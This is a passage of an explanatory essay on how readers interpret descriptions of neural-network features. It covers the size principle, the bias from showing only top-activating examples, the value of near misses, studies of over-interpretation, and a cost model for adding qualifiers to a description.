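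The partial cases that Puri and colleagues discarded could help show whether a description is vague because the feature's boundary is gradual or because there is too little evidence to be more precise. If the boundary is gradual, texts that partially express the concept should activate the feature less than clear examples do and more than unrelated texts do. If some of these texts activate it very strongly and others not at all, the feature probably follows a sharper rule that the explainer model missed.

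## Do examples show the boundary better than words?

A researcher can show texts or images on which a feature fires instead of describing the feature in words. The reader then works out what the examples have in common. This avoids vague phrases like "related to", but the reader still has to guess how far the pattern extends. The accuracy of that guess depends on which examples the researcher shows and whether the reader knows how the researcher chose them.

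### How people generalise from a few examples

Suppose a feature fires on the words "Monday", "Thursday" and "Sunday". Both "days of the week" and "words for time" fit these examples, but most people would probably choose the first. A Bayesian theory from psychology explains why. The reader considers several candidate sets and asks how likely the examples would be if each set were the right one. If someone draws n examples at random from a set of s items, the probability of getting any particular sequence of examples from that set is

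(1/s)^n.

An example has zero probability of being drawn from a set that doesn't contain it. Examples that fit both a small set and a large one give more support to the small one. Psychologists call this the *size principle*.

Suppose there are 70 words for time, including the seven days of the week, and the three examples are drawn at random from the words the feature fires on. If the feature fires only on days, the probability of getting these three days is (1/7)³, or 1 in 343. If it fires on all words for time, the probability is (1/70)³, or 1 in 343,000. The examples are 1,000 times as likely if the feature fires only on days, because three random words for time would rarely all be days.

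The reader predicts whether the feature fires on "noon" by adding up the probabilities of the candidate sets that contain "noon". The table assumes that the reader considers only these two sets and initially thinks they are equally likely.

| Examples seen | Likelihood ratio for "days of the week" | Chance of firing on "noon" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Monday | 10 | 9% |
| Monday, Thursday | 100 | 1% |
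| Monday, Thursday, Sunday | 1,000 | 0.1% |

More examples of the same kind make the reader expect a narrower feature. A single different example can undo this, however many similar ones the reader has already seen. If the fourth example were "noon", the probability that the feature is "days of the week" would fall to zero.

The calculation assumes the examples are a random sample of the inputs on which the feature fires. Suppose a researcher instead chose the three days first and then ran the model, and the feature fired on all of them. That result was certain under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader should still give "noon" a 50% chance.

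It isn't clear how closely people follow the size principle. Peterson (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, calls the case for treating it as a general law "far from conclusive". It may also apply less well when readers see texts on which the feature doesn't fire, because they are then sorting texts into two categories. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that leading models of categorisation and generalisation differ qualitatively, even though the two problems are closely related.

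### Why the strongest examples suggest too narrow a set

Researchers usually show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, not a random sample. Suppose a feature fires on all 70 words for time, but most strongly on days of the week. Its top three examples will all be days, and so will its top 20, because a large corpus contains each day many times. A reader who treats the top three as random draws will be 99.9% sure the feature fires only on days. This reader's predictions for the 70 words will have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1.

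Showing more of the strongest examples makes the mistake worse. After 20 of them, the same reasoning favours "days of the week" by a factor of 10²⁰.

A reader who knows how the researcher chose the examples should be less certain. Suppose that words for time fall into ten equal groups, and that a feature that fires on all of them is equally likely to fire most strongly on any group. The top examples are certain to be days if the feature fires only on days, and have a 1 in 10 chance of being days if it fires on all words for time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, whether the reader sees three examples or 20. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, there is still a 9% chance that the feature fires on "noon".

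The strongest examples also depend on the corpus. In a collection of recipes that never mentions a day of the week, the same feature's top examples might all contain "minutes". Two people who looked at the feature in different corpora could then infer concepts that have no words in common.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the classifier's accuracy and its prediction error on each image in a large test set. The table shows the average share of a neuron's total effect that came from the images with the highest activations.

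| Images included, strongest first | Share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly mattered about nine times as much as an average image, but together they accounted for almost none of the neuron's effect. One well-known method for writing descriptions used only those 15. The weaker activations it ignored could come from quite different images. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only its top images would have had no reason to expect the neuron to respond to a dog.

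These percentages are mostly of historical interest, because ResNet-50 is about a decade old and its designers didn't train its neurons to be sparse. A sparse feature is inactive on nearly all inputs, so its strongest examples probably account for a larger share of what it does. Some bias remains, though. Paulo and colleagues found that explainer models given only the top snippets of sparse features also tend to miss weaker activity.

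Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, chosen to fit its activations on all images. With invented weights, the description of the neuron above might be "3 × snow + 1 × dog". The predicted activation for an image x is

s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(cᵢ | x),

where P(cᵢ | x) is the probability that concept cᵢ appears in the image and wᵢ is its weight. A picture that certainly contains a dog and no snow gets 1, and a picture of a dog in the snow gets 4. The reader learns about the weaker concept as well as the stronger one.

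In a later crowd-sourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that these weighted descriptions matched neurons' activations best overall, ahead of prose from more recent language models. However, two of the researchers had developed the method, and the study measured agreement over all inputs, which is close to what the method is designed to maximise. The raters judged whether concepts appeared in images, so it remains unclear whether people can use a weighted list to make predictions.

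### Can people predict activations from example images?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the activations of units in Inception V1, another old image classifier. Participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to maximize the unit's activation.

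In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images. Without any references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster, and with more confidence, when they had photographs rather than synthetic images.

Guessing makes the gap look smaller than it is. If participants knew the answer on a share k of the trials and guessed on the rest, their accuracy would be

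a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

They would therefore have known the answer on 84% of the trials with photographs and 64% of those with synthetic images.

Synthetic images, which are an extreme version of the strongest examples, worked less well than photographs. This could be because extreme examples mislead people, or because the photographs looked more like the test images. Borowski and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because people want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs in practice, but it doesn't explain why they worked better.

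The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images and whether they included the lowest-activating ones. Accuracy was 73% with one strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly activating photographs and nine of the lowest-activating ones. For synthetic images, the figures were 65% and 72%. Adding more references and including the lowest-activating images both tended to help, and three participants said the lowest-activating images had been important to their decisions. Experts did no better than laypeople, so people don't seem to need any knowledge of neural networks to use this kind of display.

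High accuracy on this task doesn't show that participants had found a unit's boundary. The researchers took each pair of test photographs from opposite ends of the activation range to measure the best performance possible. Participants could succeed by choosing the photograph that looked more like the references, without working out what the unit responded to. The researchers say they were often surprised when participants found the right answer.

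Weaker activations appear to be much harder to predict. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues as showing that people can often understand a neuron's highest activations, but that understanding a larger part of the range quickly becomes difficult.

### Images compared with sentences

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared images with sentences on a harder test. They used sparse autoencoder features from two current vision models and four photo collections: two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object. They gave the test to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that can also process images, rather than to people.

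For each feature, the evaluator model had to pick which of two photographs activated it more. The vision model represented the two photographs as more alike than 99% of random pairs, but the feature was at least 85% weaker in one than in the other, so general resemblance helped much less than in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. For each combination of model and collection, the researchers tested 1,000 features on five pairs each.

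The evaluator model received either images or a sentence based on the images that most strongly activated the feature. Some conditions added the images with the lowest activations. Others added altered images, which the researchers made by raising or lowering the feature's activation inside the vision model and turning the result back into a picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3, one of the two vision models.

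| What the evaluator model received | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence based on the strongest images | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Strongest images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Strongest and lowest-activating images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Strongest, lowest-activating and altered images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Across both vision models and all four collections, replacing the sentence with the images that activated the feature most raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points. Adding the images that activated it least raised accuracy by another 5.0 points, so showing where the feature was inactive helped more than replacing the sentence with images.

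In the first comparison, the images still contain more information than the sentence, since a sentence can't include everything in a photograph. But the sentence was also based only on strong activations. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, Gu and colleagues gave the same images to the model that wrote the sentences and to the evaluator model.

| Evidence | Correct with a sentence | Correct with the images |
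|---|---|---|
| Strongest images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Strongest and altered images | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Strongest and lowest-activating images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

A sentence based only on the strongest images was about as useful as seeing those images. A sentence based on both strong and low activations was more useful than seeing the strongest images alone (67.3% versus 63.4%). Choosing better evidence can therefore improve a description even if the reader sees only words.

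The advantage of images grew to 5.8 percentage points when all the evidence was available. This may be because the instructions allowed only one concise sentence, which could not describe everything the images showed. A longer description might have narrowed the gap.

Small differences in the second table may be due to chance, since each percentage comes from 1,000 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Accuracy also depends on which features are tested. In another test with 200 features from the same model and collection, accuracy with the strongest images was 70.6% instead of 63.4%, so comparisons within one sample of features are more reliable than comparisons between samples.

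The altered images are meant to change only what the feature responds to. For one bird feature, the images that activated it most and least suggested pale tail feathers, but the bird's pose or whether it was flying could also have explained the difference. Raising the activation turned the tail feathers bright white, which suggested that the feature responds to their colour. But when the researchers ran altered images back through the vision model, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

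People might do better or worse than GPT-5.6-Terra with the same material. They can compare photographs easily, but most don't know which details distinguish similar birds. The advantage of images also may not carry over to features of language models, because the examples that activate those features are already text, so describing them doesn't require putting something visual into words. Bouchacourt and Brison's language models agreed less with one another when they read snippets than when they read prose, which is some evidence that text examples leave more room for interpretation.

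### What can words say that examples can't?

A description such as "days of the week" can name the property that makes a feature fire, whereas readers have to infer that property from an example. The sentence "The shop is closed on Monday" contains a day of the week, but it is also about a shop and about something being closed. Highlighting "Monday" narrows the choice, but the feature could still be responding to days, words for time or capitalised words.

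Sentences work less well when no common phrase describes what a feature responds to. The feature that fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't" doesn't match any familiar grammatical category, so listing the three words is shorter and clearer than describing what separates them.

Examples drawn at random are good at showing that a feature is broad. If it fires on all 70 words for time, three random examples have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all being days of the week. But examples on which the feature fires are very bad at showing exceptions.

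Suppose that the feature fires on every word for time except "noon". The reader thinks it equally likely that the feature fires on all 70 words or on these 69. Each random example favours the smaller set by a factor of only 70/69, so after n examples the likelihood ratio is

(70/69)^n.

The reader would need 209 examples before the smaller set was 20 times as likely as the larger one. One text showing that the feature doesn't fire on "noon" would give the same information, and so would the words "except 'noon'".

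### Why do feature descriptions rarely include examples?

Two standard prompts for explainer models discourage giving examples. Boggust and colleagues print the prompts for both prose methods in their comparison. The token-act-pair prompt includes the instruction "Don't list examples of words," and the max-acts prompt includes instructions to summarise the patterns found and not to focus on giving examples of important tokens. Both prompts supply only the feature's top snippets, so a reader of the description gets a summary of the strongest examples, without the examples themselves or any texts on which the feature is inactive.

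The sample answers in these prompts also teach the explainer model to generalise from very little. In one example, the only word that activates the neuron is "arrest", in a phrase about cardiac arrest, and the sample answer is "words related to physical medical conditions". Nothing in the snippets shows that the neuron would fire on "asthma". Another sample answer describes three idioms as conveying positive sentiment, although one of them, "than meets the eye", isn't particularly positive.

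A description may therefore be too broad even though the evidence behind it would lead a reader to expect something too narrow. These errors could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect this for any particular feature.

There are good reasons to avoid a bare list of words, but they don't rule out adding a few examples after a summary. An explainer model could copy the highlighted words into a list without looking for a pattern, leaving the reader to find it. The list might also be long, or look complete when it isn't. The prompts don't forbid naming an exact token when it is the pattern, and one sample answer does so. Naming the token can help readers, as it did when the semantic regex for "p.m." included those characters.

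### Combining a sentence with examples and near misses

A description could combine a sentence with a few texts on which the feature fires and a few similar texts on which it does not. The example below describes an invented feature that fires on names of days, including abbreviations, but not on other words for time.

| Part | Text | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Names of days of the week, including short forms | The feature responds to shops or meetings |
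| Strong activation | See you on **Monday**. | The name has to be the subject of the sentence |
| Weak activation | Open **Tues** to **Sat**. | Only full names count |
| Near miss | See you in March. | Any calendar word counts |
| Near miss | See you tomorrow. | Any word that refers to a day counts |

The weak activation is at least as important as the strong one, because "Tues" rules out a narrower reading, while another sentence with "Monday" would probably have added little. It would also help to state how the examples were chosen. Readers can learn more from three random texts on which the feature fires than from three of the strongest, but only if they know which they are looking at.

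The evidence for including inactive texts is encouraging but indirect. Low-activating images helped people in Borowski and colleagues' experiment and a language model in Gu and colleagues' benchmark. Borowski and colleagues also cite 2016 work by Kim and colleagues as suggesting that negative examples in particular help people understand a dataset. But the lowest-activating inputs aren't necessarily near misses, and neither the experiment nor the benchmark tested features of a language model. Near misses should in theory help more, because readers usually judge unrelated texts correctly anyway.

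Near misses can also make readers too confident in a description if the explainer model generates them from its own hypothesis about the feature. If the hypothesis is that the feature responds to days of the week, the model may suggest months as near misses but overlook "Friday" as a surname. Texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature could reveal exceptions that the hypothesis doesn't cover.

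A reader may also generalise from a near miss. After seeing that the feature doesn't fire on "March", most people would probably expect it not to fire on any month. Suppose that it actually fires on three of the 12 months. A month chosen at random has a 75% chance of being one of the nine on which it doesn't fire, so a single test would usually produce a misleading near miss. Even if the researcher tested four different months, there would be a 25% chance that the feature was inactive on all of them:

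(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) = 0.25.

Testing all 12 months would take very little extra computation, and the reader would still need to see only one of them.

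## Why do readers conclude more than an explanation says?

A reader can understand an accurate explanation and still draw a false conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that its software would have approved her loan if her income had been £2,000 higher. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that income affects the software's decisions more than any other factor.

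Readers may conclude more than an explanation says for several reasons. The relevant experiments are about a model's decisions or what a model can do. None of the participants read a feature description, so applying the results to feature descriptions is an inference.

### True, false or "cannot infer"

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people recognize what an explanation doesn't tell them. The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and most knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read about a model that used seven measurements, such as age, glucose level and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease.

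For 101 participants the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. For the other 99 it was a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. Both models are simple enough for researchers to check that an explanation is accurate, so faulty explanations couldn't have caused the participants' mistakes.

Everyone saw four types of explanation in random order. The table includes a statement that each one leaves open, taken from the decision-tree version.

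| Explanation | What participants saw | A statement it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | Bars showing how much the model relies on each measurement overall | Raising a person's BMI and age raises their predicted risk |
| Decision surface | A plot of how one person's prediction changes with two measurements, with the others fixed | BMI and glucose matter most to this person's result |
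| Counterfactual | A sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction | BMI and glucose matter most to this person's result |
| Full model | The tree, or the equation with a table of its coefficients | Blood pressure matters most to this person's result |

After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled one statement. For example, the decision surface showed whether raising a person's glucose to 135, and changing nothing else, would change the prediction. The other statement was relevant, but the explanation didn't settle it, so "cannot infer" was the right answer. For instance, an importance chart shows that the model relies on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk.

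Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each explanation was about a different disease and person, to stop participants from combining what they had learned across explanations.

| Explanation | Settled statement correct | Open statement correct |
|---|---|---|
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
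| Full model | 50% | about 27% |

For open statements, Xuan and colleagues give an exact figure only for counterfactuals, which is 39%. The other three figures are estimates from the coefficients of their logistic regression, which measure differences in log-odds. The log-odds of 39% are ln(0.39/0.61) = −0.45, and the coefficient for counterfactuals is 0.53 higher than for the full model. The full model's log-odds are therefore about −0.98, which corresponds to 27%. The same method reproduces the published figures for settled statements.

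Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time, so participants did worse than chance on open statements for every type except counterfactuals. They chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements. If they were correct on 28% of the four open statements, they must have chosen it for about 19% of the settled ones, a difference of only about nine percentage points between when it was right and when it was wrong.

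Participants who make these mistakes may still be right about the model. A higher BMI may well raise the predicted risk of diabetes. If it does, a participant who answered "true" was right, even though the chart didn't support that answer. The format tests whether people know what an explanation supports. To find out whether people can predict the model's output, researchers would also have to check each answer against the model.

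Someone who reads the feature description "mentions of coffee and related terms" may expect the feature to fire on "mug". The wording doesn't settle whether it will, though the reader may be right. A study could ask readers separately whether the description settles this and whether they expect the feature to fire.

### Were the easiest explanations the most misleading?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. Participants rated the importance chart and the decision surface as the easiest to understand. They did best on the statements that these two explanations gave enough information to judge, and worst on the statements that they didn't.

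The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it comes mostly from one type of explanation. Only counterfactuals differed significantly from the other types on open statements. Participants understood the chart and the decision surface much better than the full model, but they weren't significantly worse at recognising what the chart and the surface left open. Participants who did better on settled statements didn't do significantly better or worse on open ones.

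Some participants may have done well on the open statement about counterfactuals because they were confused. A participant who can't follow an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, and will then get the open one right. But the quarter of participants with the lowest confidence chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average, which is some evidence against this possibility.

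The fairest comparison is in the decision-tree group, where the open statement was the same for the decision surface and the counterfactual. The regression coefficients imply that about 22% of people recognised it as open after seeing the surface, and about 39% after reading the counterfactual. The counterfactual seems to have made people more cautious, but this could be because of its content or because it was a sentence instead of a picture.

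This problem affects the whole experiment, because each type of explanation came in only one medium. Xuan and colleagues chose the most common medium for each, and argue that using the same medium for all of them would have made some worse. Their choice is reasonable for comparing explanations as people usually see them, but the results can't show whether words lead to fewer unsupported conclusions than pictures do. To test that, researchers could show the same importance values to one group as a chart and to another as a sentence.

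The confidence ratings are also hard to interpret. On settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't, for all four explanation types. On open statements, people who answered correctly were less confident for the importance chart and the full model, and there was no significant difference for the decision surface and the counterfactual. So confidence was a fairly good sign that someone understood what an explanation covered, but not that they knew what it left open. However, people may choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure, which would produce the same pattern.

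### Expecting the model to agree with us

A participant who believes a high BMI is bad for people's health may assume the model has learned the same thing. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, call this *belief projection*. According to their theory, people first expect a model to make the same decision they would. They then compare its explanation with the ones they would have given, and change their minds if the explanation fits another decision better.

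The researchers tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which the classifier ResNet-50 had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two labels, one of them always correct, and guessed which one the classifier had given. Forty-one participants saw only the photograph, and another 46 also saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier.

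Participants without a map chose the correct label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs. The table shows how often participants chose the label the classifier had given.

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 86% | 83% |
| Classifier was wrong | 33% | 47% |

The maps helped people recognise some of the classifier's mistakes, but people still missed more than half. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the map made people's predictions worse.

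Yang and colleagues put their theory in the form of Bayes's rule. After seeing a map e for an image x, the probability that a person gives to label c is

P(c | e, x) ∝ P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − s_c)).

P(c | x) represents what people believe before they see the explanation, and is measured as the share of people without a map who chose c. To find s_c, the researchers asked other participants to mark the parts of each image that mattered for label c, then calculated how similar the map was to the average of these markings. A perfect match gives an s_c of 1. The constant λ, fitted to the data, controls how quickly support for a label falls as the match gets worse.

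In one of their examples, people expected "toaster", but the classifier had answered "quill". Suppose that 80% of people without a map chose "toaster" and 20% chose "quill", that the map's similarity to the drawings was 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill", and that λ was 5. (These numbers are invented.) The map then favours "quill" by a factor of

exp(5 × (0.7 − 0.2)) = 12.2.

The odds of "quill" rise from 0.25 to 3.05, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. Someone who started out more certain of "toaster" would have needed a clearer map to change their mind.

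Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success in predicting the classifier. This correlation exaggerates how well the theory explains the effect of a map, because the theory's inputs include the answers of people without maps. A better test compares the theory with a version that ignores the maps. The full theory's mean squared error was 0.014 lower (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). It was also lower than that of a version with a cruder measure of similarity, but only by 0.005. People seem to compare a map with what they would have marked themselves.

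The evidence for projection itself is less clear. People may have chosen the correct label because they expect classifiers to be accurate. The photographs were easy for humans, so a person's own answer was nearly always correct, and the experiment can't distinguish expecting the classifier to be right from expecting it to answer as they would. Separating the two would require images that people often get wrong.

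Feature descriptions would be a good place to try this, because people disagree about borderline members of ordinary categories. Researchers could first ask people which words they count as "related to coffee", and later ask which words they expect to make the coffee feature fire. If readers project their own categories, someone who includes "mug" in the first task should also expect the feature to fire on it.

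Projection would often mislead such readers. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) reviews how people and AI systems extend what they have learned to new cases. People can use common sense and knowledge of causes to form an abstract concept from a few examples, while statistical models typically depend on correlations in their data. Someone who reads the description "Morocco" will think of a country, but the feature it described fired on the letters "mor".

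### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, suggest that readers understand AI systems through the everyday ideas they use to explain human behaviour. When someone does something odd, we ask what they saw and what they took it to be. In the paper's example, debris on a self-driving car's camera makes its software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and the car speeds up, hits a bump and drives into a wall.

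| Part | In the accident |
|---|---|
| What influenced the software's picture of the world | The sign, and the debris on the camera |
| That picture of the world | The limit is 50 km/h |
| Causes that didn't influence it | The bump in the road |
| The contrast case | With a clean camera, the software would have read the sign correctly |

If an explanation omits one of these parts, readers are likely to supply it themselves, and they may guess wrong. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's classification of a cat photograph to the concept "whiskers". Readers will probably assume that the cat's whiskers activated the concept, but long grass in the background might have activated it instead. Readers who made that assumption would be surprised if the concept also activated on a photograph of a lawn.

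Of the methods that Jacovi and colleagues discuss, concept explanations are the most like feature descriptions. If an explanation mentions "striped fur", a reader might assume the contrast is with fur of a single colour when it is really with spotted fur. A near miss, such as a picture of spotted fur that doesn't activate the feature, would show the reader that spots aren't enough.

In the paper, Jacovi and colleagues analyze explanation methods and don't run an experiment with readers, but they cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues. In that study, both computer-science students and non-experts attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, particularly when the explanation was in ordinary language. If that also holds for feature descriptions, a prose description would encourage readers to assume that the network has the same concept they do.

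Xuan and colleagues' results only partly fit the theory. A counterfactual states a contrast case, and people drew the fewest unsupported conclusions from it. The full model contained everything that determined the prediction, but most participants still judged the open statement wrongly, which suggests that readers also need to be able to use the information they are given. Those who saw the decision tree, for example, tended to assume that the measurement at the top was the most important, which isn't always true.

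Some of these mistakes could also come from assumptions about relevance, rather than from everyday ideas about minds. Just as a reader may treat a stray detail as a condition, a participant who sees a plot of BMI and glucose may assume that the researchers chose these two measurements because they matter most. Xuan and colleagues chose them at random from those the model used. Telling half the participants this would show how much of the error comes from assumptions about the choice. If most of the error disappeared, everyday ideas about minds could explain only the little that remained.

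### Overrating one's own understanding

People tend to believe they understand a subject much more deeply than they do, a tendency Rozenblit and Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. According to Xuan and colleagues, a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues found the same illusion with explanations of a model's individual decisions. Participants overestimated how much they had learned and drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single cases.

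The confidence ratings in Xuan and colleagues' experiment fit this account. Participants answered about 64% of the settled statements correctly, with an average confidence of 72 out of 100. On open statements, accuracy fell to about 28%, but confidence fell only to 67. If we read these ratings as probabilities, participants were overconfident by about 8 points on settled statements and 39 points on open ones. More educated participants recognised slightly more open statements, an average of 0.17 more out of four for each step in education.

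People may not notice that they are guessing because they overestimate their understanding, but this doesn't explain why they make a particular guess. A reader who projects their own concept of coffee onto a feature would reach the same conclusions even if they weren't overconfident. Overconfidence affects whether they then check those conclusions.

Readers might be especially likely to overrate their understanding of short feature descriptions, because the words are familiar. Nearly everyone knows what "days of the week" means, and can easily mistake this for knowing what the feature does. To test this, researchers could ask readers to rate how well they understand a description, have them predict the feature's response to ten borderline texts, and then ask them to rate their understanding again. If readers had overrated their understanding, the second rating should be lower, even if nobody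 told them which answers were right.

Trying to explain something might also lead people to look for a broad rule and overlook exceptions. Jacovi and colleagues note that cognitive scientists often say the purpose of explanations is to help people generalise and predict. A neat rule does this better than a list of cases. But Xuan and colleagues asked participants to judge explanations, not produce them, so their experiment doesn't test this idea.

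If explaining makes people neglect exceptions, this would matter most in studies where participants write their own feature descriptions, such as those by Jin and colleagues and by Chiaburu and colleagues. Neither study had a comparison group that only looked at the examples. A simple test would be to show everyone ten texts, including one exception to an obvious pattern. Half the participants would write down what makes the feature fire, while the others studied the texts for the same length of time. If explaining has this effect, those who wrote an explanation should be worse at predicting the feature's response to similar exceptions.

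### From one case to a general rule

A conclusion drawn from a single explanation can be wrong. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. For one review, an explanation gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48, meaning that it contributed strongly to a positive result, and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude from these scores that the model relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

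The researchers turned these conclusions into rules and checked them on other reviews. Among words more positive than "memorable", only 3.1% had a score of at least 0.48. For the rule to hold 90% of the time, the minimum score had to drop to −0.01, which includes words that have no effect. Common function words had scores between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time, so they did sometimes affect the model.

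The rule about positive words is stricter than most readers would conclude, since few would expect every positive word to score at least 0.48. It is partly true, because only 0.2% of all words score that high. "Memorable" stood out because it had the highest score in its sentence, so we should expect similar words to score lower. A feature's strongest examples mislead readers for much the same reason. The calculation involved no human readers, so it shows how badly such a conclusion would fail but not how many people would draw it.

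In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked people to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then had them revise their estimate. The researchers call the relationship between what people see and what they then expect the *human generalization function*. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and reasoning puzzles.

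For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A small language model given both questions could predict when they would, with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the earlier answer was right. The predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a correct one, so failures seem to affect people's expectations more than successes do.

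Similar questions can mislead people about what a model can do. In one puzzle, players on a football team swap positions, and the model has to say where one of them ends up. People who saw a correct answer became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, solved the first puzzle but not the second.

Such mistakes can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine a model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who understands the limits of the first will use it only for arithmetic, and it will always be right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics, and use it equally often for all three subjects, it will be right only two-thirds of the time.

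The researchers then compared people's expectations with the answers of eight real models. When trusting a wrong answer counted as much as rejecting a right one, expectations matched GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. With this weighting, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, so people saw about a 60% chance of a correct answer on those questions, whichever model answered them.

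The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is too small to conclude much about capable models, especially as the researchers used a language model to estimate people's expectations and used only 500 pairs of questions. All eight models are also long out of date, and people may generalise differently now that they have more experience with language models.

If failures also carry more weight when people read about features, one text on which a feature unexpectedly doesn't fire should change a reader's expectations more than another text on which it does. Near misses would then be an efficient way to correct a reader who expects too much. But an unrepresentative near miss, such as "March" for a feature that fires on three other months, would also do more harm.

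## How much detail should a description carry?

A qualifier such as "in political text" can stop readers from expecting a feature to fire where it doesn't. But it can also make them rule out text where the feature does fire, and it takes time to read. A qualifier improves a description only if the mistakes it prevents outweigh the mistakes it causes and the extra reading time.

### When is a qualifier worth adding?

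As before, R is the set of inputs on which a reader expects the feature to fire, and F is the set on which it does fire. Write R \ F for the inputs in R but not in F, which are false alarms, and F \ R for the inputs in F but not in R, which are misses. The cost of a description is

C = a|R \ F| + m|F \ R| + tL,

where a is the harm from one false alarm, m is the harm from one miss, L is the length in words, and t is the price of reading a word. A qualifier of n words that removes x false alarms and adds y misses lowers the cost only if

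ax > my + tn.

Some of the new misses may come from a wrong qualifier and others from readers mistaking an incidental detail for a condition, but the harm is the same.

Suppose that a feature fires when bad weather stops something from going ahead, usually a journey. Here are three possible descriptions of it:

- Bare: "bad weather"
- Medium: "bad weather that disrupts travel"
- Long: "bad weather that disrupts travel, particularly snow or ice that cancels trains or flights, often in news reports"

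A reader judges 100 texts, 40 of which make the feature fire. With the bare description, the reader wrongly includes walks in the rain. With the medium one, the reader still includes slow journeys that went ahead, and leaves out a football match called off because of fog. With the long one, the reader also rules out floods and blocked roads. The table gives invented error counts and the total time in minutes, assuming that a false alarm wastes one minute and each word takes 0.005 minutes (0.3 seconds) to read.

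| Description | Words | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss wastes 1 minute | Cost if a miss wastes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 2 | 30 | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Medium | 5 | 8 | 4 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Long | 18 | 2 | 12 | 14.1 | 122.1 |

The medium description is best if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. If a miss is ten times worse, the bare description is best, because its 30 false alarms do less harm than the medium description's four misses. The bare description becomes better than the medium one when a miss wastes more than about 5.5 minutes. The long description is best only if a miss wastes less than about 45 seconds.

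Someone screening for dangerous text would probably worry a lot about misses, while someone using a feature to delete text automatically might worry more about false alarms, so the same description can't be best for both.

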